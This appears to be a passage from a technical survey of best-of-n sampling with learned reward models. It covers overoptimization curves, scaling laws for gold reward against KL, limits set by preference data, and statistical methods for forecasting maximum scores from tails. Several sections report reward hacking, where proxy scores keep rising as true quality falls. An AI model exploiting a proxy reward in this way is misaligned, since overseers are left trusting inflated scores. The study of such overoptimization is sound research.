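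In the cases they classify as reward hacking, accuracy with the same Skywork model fell from 16.2% at n = 256 to 4.9% at n = 8,192. The end of that curve depends on very few answers. A sample of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 includes the pool's highest-scoring answer 82% of the time without replacement and 56% of the time with replacement. If that answer is wrong, measured accuracy drops steeply near the end of the curve, whatever the shape of the tails.

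They also tested n* as a stopping point, estimating the two groups from unlabelled scores. At a budget of 8,192, stopping there left overall accuracy with the same model almost unchanged, at 39.4%, and raised accuracy in the reward-hacking cases from 4.9% to 8.6%. This is some evidence that the estimated spreads help predict later declines, but most of the decline remained.

### What ranks from a finite pool can reveal

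*Whether or Where?* starts from correctness and score ranks, so its analysis needs no Gaussian assumption. Given K scored and labelled answers to each prompt, an analyst can compute the average success rate exactly for every n up to K when sampling without replacement. Every turn in the curve of success rate against n must correspond to a turn in the pool's correctness by score rank. The rank of the turn also indicates the n at which the success rate begins to decline, because u^n·(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1). A turn at the 97.5th percentile, as in the example with σw = 1.25, has its largest effect near n = 39.

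A pool of K answers gives very little information about ranks above 1 − 1/K. If two versions of C agree below rank 1 − δ, their success rates at n differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n, which is at most nδ. For example, if the highest-scoring millionth of answers are all incorrect, the success rate at n = 10,000 changes by at most one percentage point. At n = 5 million, more than 99% of batches contain one of these answers, so the success rate is below 1%.

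The paper concludes that no pool of answers can rule out a decline in the success rate when n exceeds the pool's size, and rare errors with power-law scores could cause one. The same inequality applies to a falling success rate. If the highest-scoring one in a million answers were all correct, a rate that fell throughout the pool would eventually recover.

Gold reward can also decline even when the score ranks answers well on average. The paper proves that if the error is Gaussian with a spread that depends on gold reward, the selected answer's gold reward tends to the level with the largest error spread as n grows. This extends the comparison of correct and incorrect answers to graded quality. It holds because the spread affects the logarithm of the density in proportion to the square of the score, while the gold reward affects it only in proportion to the score.

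In simulations where the score had larger errors for worse answers, average gold reward had fallen from its peak by n = 512 in four of six settings. In one of those four, the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet average gold reward peaked at n = 32.

Accuracy rarely declined as n grew in the paper's tests of trained reward models, which used much smaller pools than those of Yano and colleagues. The paper tested 13 reward models on five tasks from PPE, a public benchmark with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was less accurate than the average answer, and all six were on the Python programming task MBPP+. On that task, accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With Starling-RM-7B-alpha, accuracy began falling at n = 2 and was 16.5 points lower at n = 32 than at n = 1.

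A second test used 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems. None of four reward models showed a statistically supported decline in accuracy when scoring the question and answer together. When Tulu-3 8B scored the MATH answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6.0 points by n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). There was no statistically supported decline when a placeholder replaced the question in the usual chat format. The missing question alone therefore does not explain the decline, and the change of format may have contributed.

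Declines are rare at n = 32 and n = 256, which is compatible with the frequent warning signs in the data from Yano and colleagues. A larger spread among incorrect answers is a warning about the limit of large n, and the decline at moderate n can be small. The Gaussian example with a spread gap of 0.25 loses only about one percentage point between its peak and n = 100.

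## Measured curves of reward against KL in trained reward models

The best-known experiment on trained reward models produced a formula for gold reward, although later papers often credit such experiments with a square-root law for the proxy score. The proxy scores in that experiment seemed to grow roughly in proportion to √KL at large divergences, but no formula the experimenters tried fitted them well. A 2026 experiment also fitted gold reward, as a function of the amount of preference data instead of n.

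### The gold-reward formula

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their reference policy was a GPT-3-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, and they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels.

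With d = √KL, they fitted the gold reward of best-of-n sampling with

gold gain ≈ d(α − βd) = α√KL − β·KL.

This curve grows roughly in proportion to √KL at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where KL is four times its value at the peak. If gold reward peaks at 4 nats, or n ≈ 150, the formula predicts that the whole gain is gone at 16 nats, or n ≈ 24 million. Beyond that point the curve falls without limit, so the formula cannot hold at every n if gold reward has a minimum.

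Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and report that the formula predicted gold reward accurately. Accurate prediction beyond the original range is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

For reinforcement learning they preferred d(α − β·log d). The two shapes are hard to tell apart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL fit about as well.

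A simple model explains the α term. If the proxy score is a Gaussian gold reward plus independent Gaussian error, the expected gold gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain, equal to the share of the proxy's variance that comes from gold reward. Under this model gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to the proxy's scores being less reliable on answers unlike those in its training data.

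Mroueh derives a bound with a similar shape for exponentially tilted policies. If the proxy's overestimate of gold reward grows by at least δ per nat, the gold gain is at most σ√(2KL) − δ·KL′, where KL′ is the divergence of a policy tilted towards gold reward. The bound assumes this growth and does not explain it. He also considers a proxy that is within ε of gold reward on every answer. By his argument, the gold and proxy gains of best-of-n then differ by at most 2ε at every n. Gold reward can therefore keep falling while the proxy score rises only if the proxy's errors are large on some answers.

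### The proxy curve

Gao and colleagues tried fitting a straight line in √KL to the proxy score. The measured curve looked nearly straight but was slightly concave, and the line fitted poorly. They also fitted the gold reward formula to the proxy score, which gave a much smaller β than for gold reward but predicted too little proxy reward at higher KL. They concluded that the proxy scores for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning appear to eventually grow roughly linearly in √KL, and left a better account to future work.

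Some later descriptions miss this distinction. Mroueh writes that the experiments showed √KL scaling for proxy rewards, and the 2024 paper on direct alignment calls the reinforcement learning formula a law for "reward model scores". Aouad and colleagues correctly describe it as a law for gold reward.

The slight concavity is informative. The table shows how fast the gain rises per unit of √KL for three score distributions.

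| Score distribution | From n = 1 to 2 | From n = 2 to 16 | From n = 16 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 1.28 | 1.31 | 1.37 |
| Standard Gaussian, with 10% of scores replaced by −4 | 1.86 | 1.42 | 1.39 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 1.14 | 2.06 | 3.81 |

Exactly Gaussian scores give a slightly convex curve, and exponential scores a strongly convex one. A concave proxy curve is therefore evidence against exponential or heavier tails over the measured range. A few very low scores also produce the bend, so the upper tail need not be lighter than a Gaussian's. In the second row, these low scores reduce the mean by 0.4. Even a small batch usually contains a better score, so the gain rises quickly at small n and then follows the Gaussian curve.

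Other reward models do produce such low scores. *BEACON* (2025), which uses a Gaussian model to decide when to stop sampling, found roughly normal scores for a typical prompt under a Nemotron reward model, but sometimes mostly high scores with a few very low ones. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts and found that all four distributions were skewed towards low values, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. OpenAI tested different reward models, so low outliers are only a possible explanation for the bend.

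### Why limited preference data caps gold reward

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, but found no clean rule for α and β. Aouad and colleagues addressed this question with their model of independent Gaussian gold rewards with standard deviation σ. If annotators compare M pairs and a given answer suits the prompt with probability p, the two limits on a policy with divergence of at most K combine into

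gold gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K term is the ceiling for every policy with sub-Gaussian scores. The data term follows in four steps:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. Given the data, every other answer still has an average expected gold reward, so choosing it gains nothing.
2. The gain is therefore at most the mean of Z, the larger of zero and the best compared answer's advantage over the average, counting only answers that suit the prompt.
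3. For any t > 0, the mean of e^(tZ) is at most 1 + 2pM·e^(t²σ²/2), which is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2).
4. The rest of the proof is that of the maximal inequality, with 1 + 2pM in place of n.

With p = 5%, the data term limits the gain to 2.9σ for 600 comparisons and 4.5σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by 58%. The data term becomes the tighter limit once K exceeds 4.1 nats with 600 comparisons, or 10.3 nats with 300,000.

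The same upper bound holds when the labels are noisy. The matching construction compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which gives a full ranking, but of far fewer than 2M answers. This roughly halves the logarithm of the number of answers, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about √2 when data is the limit.

The theory alone does not explain why the top proxy score keeps rising. The ideal proxy in this model gives each answer its expected gold reward, so all uncompared answers get the same score and the top proxy score also levels off. A trained network gives new answers different scores. Some of that variation is unrelated to gold reward but still widens the proxy's distribution, and the highest of n proxy scores rises with n at a rate that depends on the tail of that distribution. Gold reward stays below the cap throughout. It can also fall if answers with spuriously high scores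 are selected more often at large n, although the bound is equally compatible with a plateau.

### The 2026 experiment

To test the data term, Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold reward and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as the proxies. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena users. Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated the answers.

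They tested each proxy on 128 other prompts with 8,192 answers each, which allows n up to 8,192, or a KL of 8.0 nats. For each number of training comparisons M, they took the highest average gold gain over a grid of n values. They then fitted a + b·f(M) to these maxima for ten proxies, with M between 600 and 300,000. The main fit therefore gives the gain at the best n as a function of M, rather than the gain as a function of n.

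| Proxy, labels and method | R² for √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noiseless, tilted policy | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly support logarithmic growth over growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the logarithm needs a square root. For the 0.6B proxy, a paired t-test finds no significant difference between √log M and log M, with or without label noise, and log M fits slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger noiseless proxies, √log M fits significantly better (p < 0.05 after correction for multiple tests). The R² values of 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract cover only the noiseless settings. In the four noisy settings, where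 about a third of the labels were changed, R² is between 94.7% and 96.3%.

The two formulas are almost impossible to tell apart over this range because √log M only increases from 2.53 to 3.55. Even if gold reward followed √log M exactly at ten evenly spaced points, a fit to log M would have an R² of 0.998. The gap of 0.007 for the 4B proxy is larger than an exact √log M law would produce, so those points flatten somewhat faster than √log M, though with only ten points this could be chance.

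The fit does not test the value of p either. If 2p were 1/300 and the gain followed √log(1 + 2pM) exactly, √log M would still fit with an R² of 0.999. The test prompts and their answers are also new, so p has to represent how well preferences generalise from one prompt to another, which nobody has measured directly.

The smallest dataset contains 600 comparisons from only two prompts, while the largest covers 1,000 prompts, so the experiment also cannot separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. The cap on n may also limit the gain. With p = 5%, the data term would exceed 8.0 nats at about 30,000 comparisons, and beyond that the largest n in the grid would be the limit rather than the amount of data.

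### Averaging curves and pooling scores

These experiments all average over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can look very different. When OpenAI's model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy score of the selected answer rose from −0.19 at n = 1 to 0.95 at n = 30,000. The gold reward rose from −0.52 at n = 1 to 0.48 at n = 10, where the selected answer was "A sponge". It then fell to −0.34 at n = 100 and ended at 0.55 at n = 30,000.

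Averaging over prompts preserves the square-root law when each prompt's scores are Gaussian. If the scores for prompt i have standard deviation σ_i, and m_n is the expected maximum of n standard Gaussians, the expected gain for that prompt is σ_i·m_n. The average gain is then m_n times the average σ_i, so differences in spread between prompts only rescale the curve's height. The prompts' mean scores don't affect the average gain because each gain is measured from its own prompt's mean.

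Pooling the scores of all prompts into one histogram gives a different result, because the pool is a mixture of distributions. Faria and Smith note that the component with the larger variance typically controls the tail of a Gaussian mixture. With many prompts, the pooled tail can have a different form from the tail of any single prompt. Suppose each prompt's scores are Gaussian with mean zero, and the variance follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 across prompts. The pooled scores then have a Laplace distribution, whose tail is exponential.

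| n | Average over prompts of the expected maximum | Expected maximum of n scores from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.57 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 2.22 | 3.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.87 | 4.80 |
| 10,000 | 3.41 | 6.43 |

The pooled histogram predicts growth proportional to KL, while the actual benchmark curve grows like √KL. Other distributions of the variance across prompts would give the pooled scores a power-law tail, even if the scores for each prompt were Gaussian. This matters for real reward models, since *BEACON* found that the mean and variance of the scores differ from prompt to prompt.

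Dividing a correctly averaged gain by the pooled standard deviation is less harmful, because it rescales the curve without changing its shape. Aouad and colleagues do this, using each proxy's standard deviation over the whole evaluation pool. If mean reward varies as much between prompts as reward does between answers to one prompt, the gain looks 29% smaller than it would in units of the within-prompt standard deviation. The heights of such curves are therefore hard to compare between proxies.

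Averaging over prompts can also hide a minority of prompts with heavier tails. If 90% of prompts had standard Gaussian scores and 10% had exponential scores with mean 1, the exponential prompts would not contribute half of the average curve's slope until log n ≈ 40, far beyond any practical n. A developer worried about a few prompts should plot them separately.

### Other recent measurements

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, drew 256 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from three small models, which allows exact averages for every n up to 256 (a KL of 4.5 nats). They mainly studied "rent", the amount by which normalised proxy reward exceeds normalised gold reward. Rent was 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher when the proxy was built on the same base model family as the policy. Most of this difference was present at n = 1, and it barely changed up to n =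 256. A constant bonus cancels out of the gain, so it does not affect the growth curve.

In Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy reward came without a matching gain in gold reward. Gold reward levelled off instead of falling substantially, which they attribute to their KL penalty. Most of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

Individual score distributions offer more direct evidence about the tail. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* checked nine other distributions and found that the Gaussian fit to the top 20% of Skywork scores held in those too. For a prompt with scores like these, the expected proxy score would follow the Gaussian curve once n is large enough for the highest-scoring sample to come from the top 20%, but usually with a constant offset, so a line forced through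 zero would fit badly.

### Telling √KL from KL

Distinguishing the growth laws requires the average proxy gain within prompts, measured on the reward model's original scale. Gold reward is unsuitable because its curve also reflects errors in the proxy. The plot should extend well beyond n = 100, because at small KL the gain grows as the square root of KL for almost any score distribution. It should also allow for an offset.

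Reward can look equally straight plotted against KL or √KL. A straight line in KL through the exact Gaussian gains at n = 16 and n = 1,000 is 4% too low at n = 100 and 6% too high at n = 10,000. For exponential scores, a straight line in √KL through the same two values of n is 7% too high at n = 100 and 7% too low at n = 10,000. R² can be close to 1 despite errors of this size, so the plot needs error bars and the residuals from each fit. Fitting the exponent of KL is no safer, because an offset or a lower-order term changes the estimate.

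The table shows the rise in the expected maximum from n = 512 to 1,024 divided by the rise from n = 64 to 128. This ratio of the gains from two doublings does not depend on the offset or unit of the scores.

| Score distribution | Later rise divided by earlier rise |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.13 |
| Gaussian | 0.81 |
| Exponential | 1.00 |
| Tail exp(−√x) | 1.41 |
| Power law with α = 3 | 2.0 |

Averaging over prompts does not change the ratio if their distributions differ only in mean and spread. A ratio near 0.8 would support √KL, a ratio near 1 would support KL, and a ratio clearly above 1 would suggest a higher power of KL or even faster growth.

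Estimating the ratio takes many answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both use an estimator from the WebGPT paper that averages over every possible batch. With N scored answers in ascending order of proxy score, the ith answer wins a random batch of n with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the proxy scores by these probabilities gives an unbiased estimate of the expected maximum, and weighting the gold rewards gives the expected gold reward. At n = N all of the weight falls on one answer per prompt, so the right-hand end of the curve is its least reliable part.

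Existing data would be enough for this test. Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, which would determine the ratio to within a few per cent, by a rough calculation for Gaussian scores.

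## Predicting the maximum at large n from a small sample

With N scored answers to a prompt, averaging the maximum over subsets of size n gives an unbiased estimate of the expected maximum for any n up to N. Predicting beyond N requires an assumption about the tail, and the prediction is very sensitive to it. When n is 100 times N, a shape parameter of 0.1 instead of 0 can raise the predicted maximum's height above a threshold by about half.

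### Every n up to N

*WebGPT* (2021) notes that estimating best-of-n by averaging the top scores of many batches of n answers takes a great many answers when n is large. Its subset estimator, which Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues also used, needs only one pool of N answers. It weights the ith lowest score, s_i, by C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), the share of subsets of size n in which s_i is the highest, and sums the weighted scores. For the scores 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, the estimates are as follows.

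| n | Weights on 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 8.0 |

*OrderGrad* (2026) gives a short proof that the estimator is unbiased. A random subset of n scores, chosen without looking at their values, has the same distribution as n fresh scores, so its maximum has the same mean as the maximum of n fresh scores. Averaging the maxima over all subsets of size n doesn't change that mean.

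With thousands of answers, the binomial coefficients are too large for ordinary floating-point numbers. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids this by cancelling their common factors. An equivalent method gives the top score a weight of n/N, then multiplies the weight of each s_i by (i − n)/(i − 1) to get the weight of s_(i−1).

### Noise near n = N

The estimate becomes noisier as n grows because the top score has weight n/N. A single exceptional answer contributes 1% of its score to the estimate when n = N/100 and its full score when n = N.

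When scores are exponential, we can calculate the estimate's standard deviation exactly. The gaps between consecutive ranked scores are independent, and the gap between the jth and (j + 1)th highest is exponential with mean 1/j. The estimate is the sum of these gaps, each multiplied by the probability that a random subset contains at least one of the top j answers. Adding the variances of these terms for N = 1,000 gives the standard deviations below.

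| n | Expected maximum | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 6.79 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.28 |

Estimates at neighbouring values of n share the same top scores, so their errors are correlated. As a result, the estimated curve looks smooth even when its values at the largest n are far from the true ones.

In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) credit the subset estimator to a 2020 paper by Tang and colleagues on reporting hyperparameter search results. They compared it with an estimator that samples with replacement and gives s_i the weight (i/N)^n − ((i − 1)/N)^n. For the five scores above, this gives 6.9 at n = 5 instead of 8. In simulations with 30 samples, the with-replacement estimator was too low on average but had the smaller mean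 squared error, and they recommend it.

That recommendation suits a single search better than a benchmark curve. For exponential scores at n = N, sampling with replacement has a bias of −0.46 but lowers the standard deviation from the subset estimator's 1.28 to 0.98. Averaging over prompts shrinks the standard deviation but not the bias, so the subset estimator is more accurate with four or more prompts. The bias also flattens the curve near n = N, which could make a tail look lighter than it is.

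*WebGPT* applied the weights to the scores of a second reward model, trained on separate data, to account for over-optimisation of the first. When each answer has several scores, *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026) selects an answer using some of them and evaluates it with one that was not used for selection. It averages the weights within each group of tied selection scores so that the order of the answers in the file does not affect the result.

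### A Gaussian fitted to the top scores

To forecast beyond the sample, *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* assumes that the score density above some quantile is exactly a Gaussian density with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The rest of the distribution can have any shape with a finite second moment. If α is the share of scores in the Gaussian region, the method uses only the top α/2, to stay clear of irregularities at the boundary. It takes four steps:

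1. Draw m scores and keep those above the empirical 1 − α/2 quantile.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the scores kept.
3. Find the μ and σ of the Gaussian whose top α/2 has that mean and standard deviation.
4. Predict μ + σ·m_n for best-of-n, where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard Gaussians.

The paper sets α to 0.2, so the fit uses the top 10%. The top 10% of a standard Gaussian has mean 1.755 and standard deviation 0.411. Step 3 therefore divides the observed standard deviation by 0.411 to get σ, then subtracts 1.755σ from the observed mean to get μ.

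Its Theorem 1 bounds the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, and once m exceeds a constant times log(1/δ), the error is at most a constant times

√(log n·log(1/δ)/m) + (1 − α/2)^n.

The first term comes from estimating μ and σ. The second accounts for batches with no score in the fitted region, and it is below 0.00003 when α = 0.2 and n = 100. Quadrupling m halves the first term, while squaring n raises it by only 41%. This slow growth depends on the tail staying Gaussian at scores beyond the sample; otherwise the theorem does not apply.

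The theorem gives no numerical constant, but the usual large-sample approximation gives one for Gaussian scores. With σ = 1, α = 0.2 and n = 1,000, the forecast has a standard error of about 5.9/√m, which is 0.08 for m = 5,000 and 0.73 for m = 65. Fitting a Gaussian to all m scores would reduce the standard error to 2.5/√m, but this assumes that the whole distribution is Gaussian.

The evidence for the assumption comes from one problem in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The researchers took two partial answers by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and used Skywork-Reward-V2 to score 5,000 completions of each. A Gaussian fitted to all 5,000 scores gave Q–Q plots with R² of 0.985 and 0.971. Fitting only the top 20% raised these to 0.996 and 0.999. An exponential tail would give about 0.98 on the same plot in a large sample, so the measurements favour a Gaussian over an exponential, but by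 less than the high R² suggests.

### Searching with the forecasts

The paper uses the forecasts to decide how to allocate samples. Its search generates several 100-token openings, completes each one m times, predicts the best score each could reach, and uses the remaining budget on the most promising one. For a budget of 1,000 answers, it compares eight openings with 65 completions each. Each fit then uses only six or seven scores, so the forecasts are poor estimates of the maximum, but they may still be good enough to rank openings that differ widely.

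A simple model shows why this can beat independent sampling. Suppose a score is the sum of two independent Gaussian contributions, one from the opening and one from the completion, each with standard deviation 1. Best-of-n selects on the total, which has standard deviation √2, and gains about √2·√(2 log n). An oracle that found the best of n openings and then the best of n completions would gain 2·√(2 log n), which best-of-n would need about n² answers to match. The paper proves a much smaller advantage for its own search, which in this example is equivalent to best-of-n with at least n^1.125 answers for sufficiently large n.

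On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with 1,000 answers per problem, the top scores added up as follows.

| Answering model | Best-of-1,000 | Tail-guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 92.9 | 120.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 247.1 | 256.0 |

The difference per problem is 0.91 for the smaller model and 0.30 for the larger one. With Llama and a budget of 500, choosing openings by predicted maximum gave a total of 91.2, and choosing by average score gave 61.5. This supports using the tail rather than the mean. These totals are reward-model scores, so they do not measure whether the models solved more problems. The main experiments also do not compare the predicted maxima with the actual ones.

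The claim that the search needs fewer samples is less certain. The paper reports that the search with 500 answers matched best-of-1,000 for Qwen on AIME 2024, with totals of 338.1 and 337.9. But it also reports 247.1 for best-of-1,000 in the same setting, so at least one of the two best-of-1,000 figures is probably mislabelled.

Forecasts of the maximum can also help divide a sampling budget between prompts. For Gaussian scores with standard deviation σ, one more answer to a prompt that already has n raises the expected maximum by about σ/(n√(2 log n)), so the best division gives a prompt with twice the standard deviation nearly twice as many answers.

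### Generalised Pareto fits

A more general method lets the data determine the shape of the tail. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the mid-1970s, concerns the amounts by which scores exceed a threshold u. If the score distribution belongs to one of the three domains of attraction, then for a high enough threshold

P(S > u + y, given S > u) ≈ (1 + γy/β)^(−1/γ).

This is the generalised Pareto distribution with scale β and shape γ, where γ is the extreme value index. At γ = 0 it becomes the exponential tail e^(−y/β), and for negative γ the reward has an upper limit of u + β/|γ|.

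If k of N scores exceed u, a batch of n contains about nk/N exceedances. When that number is well above 1, and γ is below 1, the forecast is

expected maximum ≈ u + (β/γ)·(Γ(1 − γ)·(nk/N)^γ − 1),

or u + β·(log(nk/N) + 0.577) when γ = 0.

In a sample of 1,000 scores with the threshold at the 95th percentile, 50 scores exceed the threshold. If they exceed it by 1 unit on average, then β = 1 − γ for each possible γ, because the mean exceedance under the model is β/(1 − γ). The table gives the forecast height above the threshold.

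| γ | β | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 8.9 | 13.5 |

Changing γ from 0 to 0.1 raises the forecast by 16% when n equals the sample size and by 49% when n is 100 times the sample size. Fifty exceedances are too few to distinguish the two values, because the standard error of γ is about 0.14 by Zhou's formula. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 400 exceedances, which requires 8,000 scores if the threshold stays at the same percentile.

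A second error comes from using a threshold that is too low for the limit to be accurate, and more data does not remove it. Gaussian scores have γ = 0 in the limit, but matching the mean and variance of the exceedances above a Gaussian's 95th percentile gives γ = −0.13. The fitted distribution therefore ends at 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. It predicts an expected maximum of 4.14 at n = 100,000, while the true value is 4.38. Setting γ to its limiting value of 0 gives 5.45, which is worse.

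### When another draw pays

A decision to stop sampling needs a forecast only slightly beyond the answers already drawn. The expected improvement from one more answer is the probability that it beats the current best, multiplied by the average margin when it does. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* measures the margin in ranks, so that the rule does not depend on the reward model's scale. If the best answer so far has rank u, the expected improvement from N_2 more answers is the integral of 1 − v^(N_2) from u to 1:

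N_2/(N_2 + 1) − u + u^(N_2 + 1)/(N_2 + 1).

If the best answer so far has percentile rank u, on a scale from 0 to 1, one more answer raises the best rank by (1 − u)²/2 on average. If another answer is worth sampling only when this gain exceeds c, sampling one at a time should stop once the best rank reaches 1 − √(2c). For c = 0.0002, this threshold is 0.98. Reaching it takes 50 answers on average, and the final answer has a mean rank of 0.99. Best-of-n needs 99 answers to achieve the same mean.

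Drawing answers one at a time is slow, so the method uses at most two batches. After the first, it compares the expected improvement from a second batch with the cost of the extra answers and the predicted waiting time. If the first batch is slow, the second will probably be slow too, so the method stops at a lower rank.

The true rank of the best answer is unknown, so the method estimates it as Kalayci and colleagues do, by fitting an exponential distribution to the exponentiated scores above the median. This estimate tends to be too high, and using it directly understated the expected improvement by 49% when both batches had 40 answers. A regression trained on other prompts corrects the estimate by predicting a whole distribution for the rank. This reduced the average error to 1% for batches of 40 and to at most 10% for the other batch sizes tested.

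Forecasts for single prompts remained poor. With two batches of 40, the typical error was 0.015, larger than the average improvement of 0.012 being predicted. For continuous scores, always predicting that average would give a typical error of about 0.018, so using the 40 scores and the regression reduced this error by only about 15%.

The tests covered 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set, with 960 scores for each of 100 prompts. About 0.4% of answers should outscore the best of 240, but Gaussians fitted to all 240 scores predicted 1.8% on average. The upper tails were therefore lighter than a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, so a forecast using the overall standard deviation would usually have been too high. A generalised Pareto tail gave less accurate ranks than the exponential fit at every batch size tried.

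In simulations without a cost for waiting, the method matched the mean rank of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer answers. Knowing the true ranks would have saved 25.0%, so errors in estimating the distribution eliminated more than half of the possible saving. When waiting time had a high cost and grew in proportion to batch size, the method reduced the combined cost by 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for a version that ignored the first batch's speed. When waiting time did not depend on batch size, the method saved almost nothing.

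### Checks before trusting an extrapolation

The most direct way to check a forecast is to choose an n small enough to test with the available data. With 8,192 answers to each prompt, a developer can fit the tail to 80 of them, forecast the maximum at n = 800, and compare the result with the subset estimate from the remaining 8,112. The two sets should not overlap, or the same exceptional answers will influence both numbers. Averaging the signed errors over many prompts reveals a bias that the noise for a single prompt would hide. An accurate forecast at ten times the sample size is still weak evidence of accuracy at 100 times, since a rare heavy-tailed component may not yet have appeared.

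The fit should also be stable as the threshold rises. If a generalised Pareto distribution holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold u′, where γ stays the same and β becomes β + γ(u′ − u). In a Gaussian tail fit, μ and σ should stay the same. Fits to the top 20%, 10%, 5% and 2% share their highest scores, so they will agree to some extent automatically. A steady drift in estimates that should stay constant is therefore a warning, even when each change is within the standard error.

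Ties can come from rounding as well as from coarse marking scales. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* stored scores in the 16-bit format bfloat16, and only 6% to 40% of a prompt's scores were distinct. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.125. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, doubling n from 512 to 1,024 raises the Gaussian maximum by only 0.20, so rounding on that scale can distort a fit to a few dozen exceedances. Counting the distinct values above the threshold shows whether this is a problem, and rescoring at higher precision removes the ties that rounding caused.

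Finally, each prompt should have its own fit, because pooling prompts with different spreads changes the shape of the tail. Separate fits bias the average forecast upward, since overestimating γ raises a forecast by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. In the example with 50 exceedances, γ = 0.14 and γ = −0.14 give forecasts of 16.2 and 5.8 at n = 100,000. Their average is 11.0, while γ = 0 gives 9.1. Estimating one γ for all prompts, with a separate threshold and β for each, reduces this bias but assumes that the prompts share a tail shape. Held-out answers can test that assumption too. If it fails, the forecasts will be consistently too high for some prompts and too low for others.
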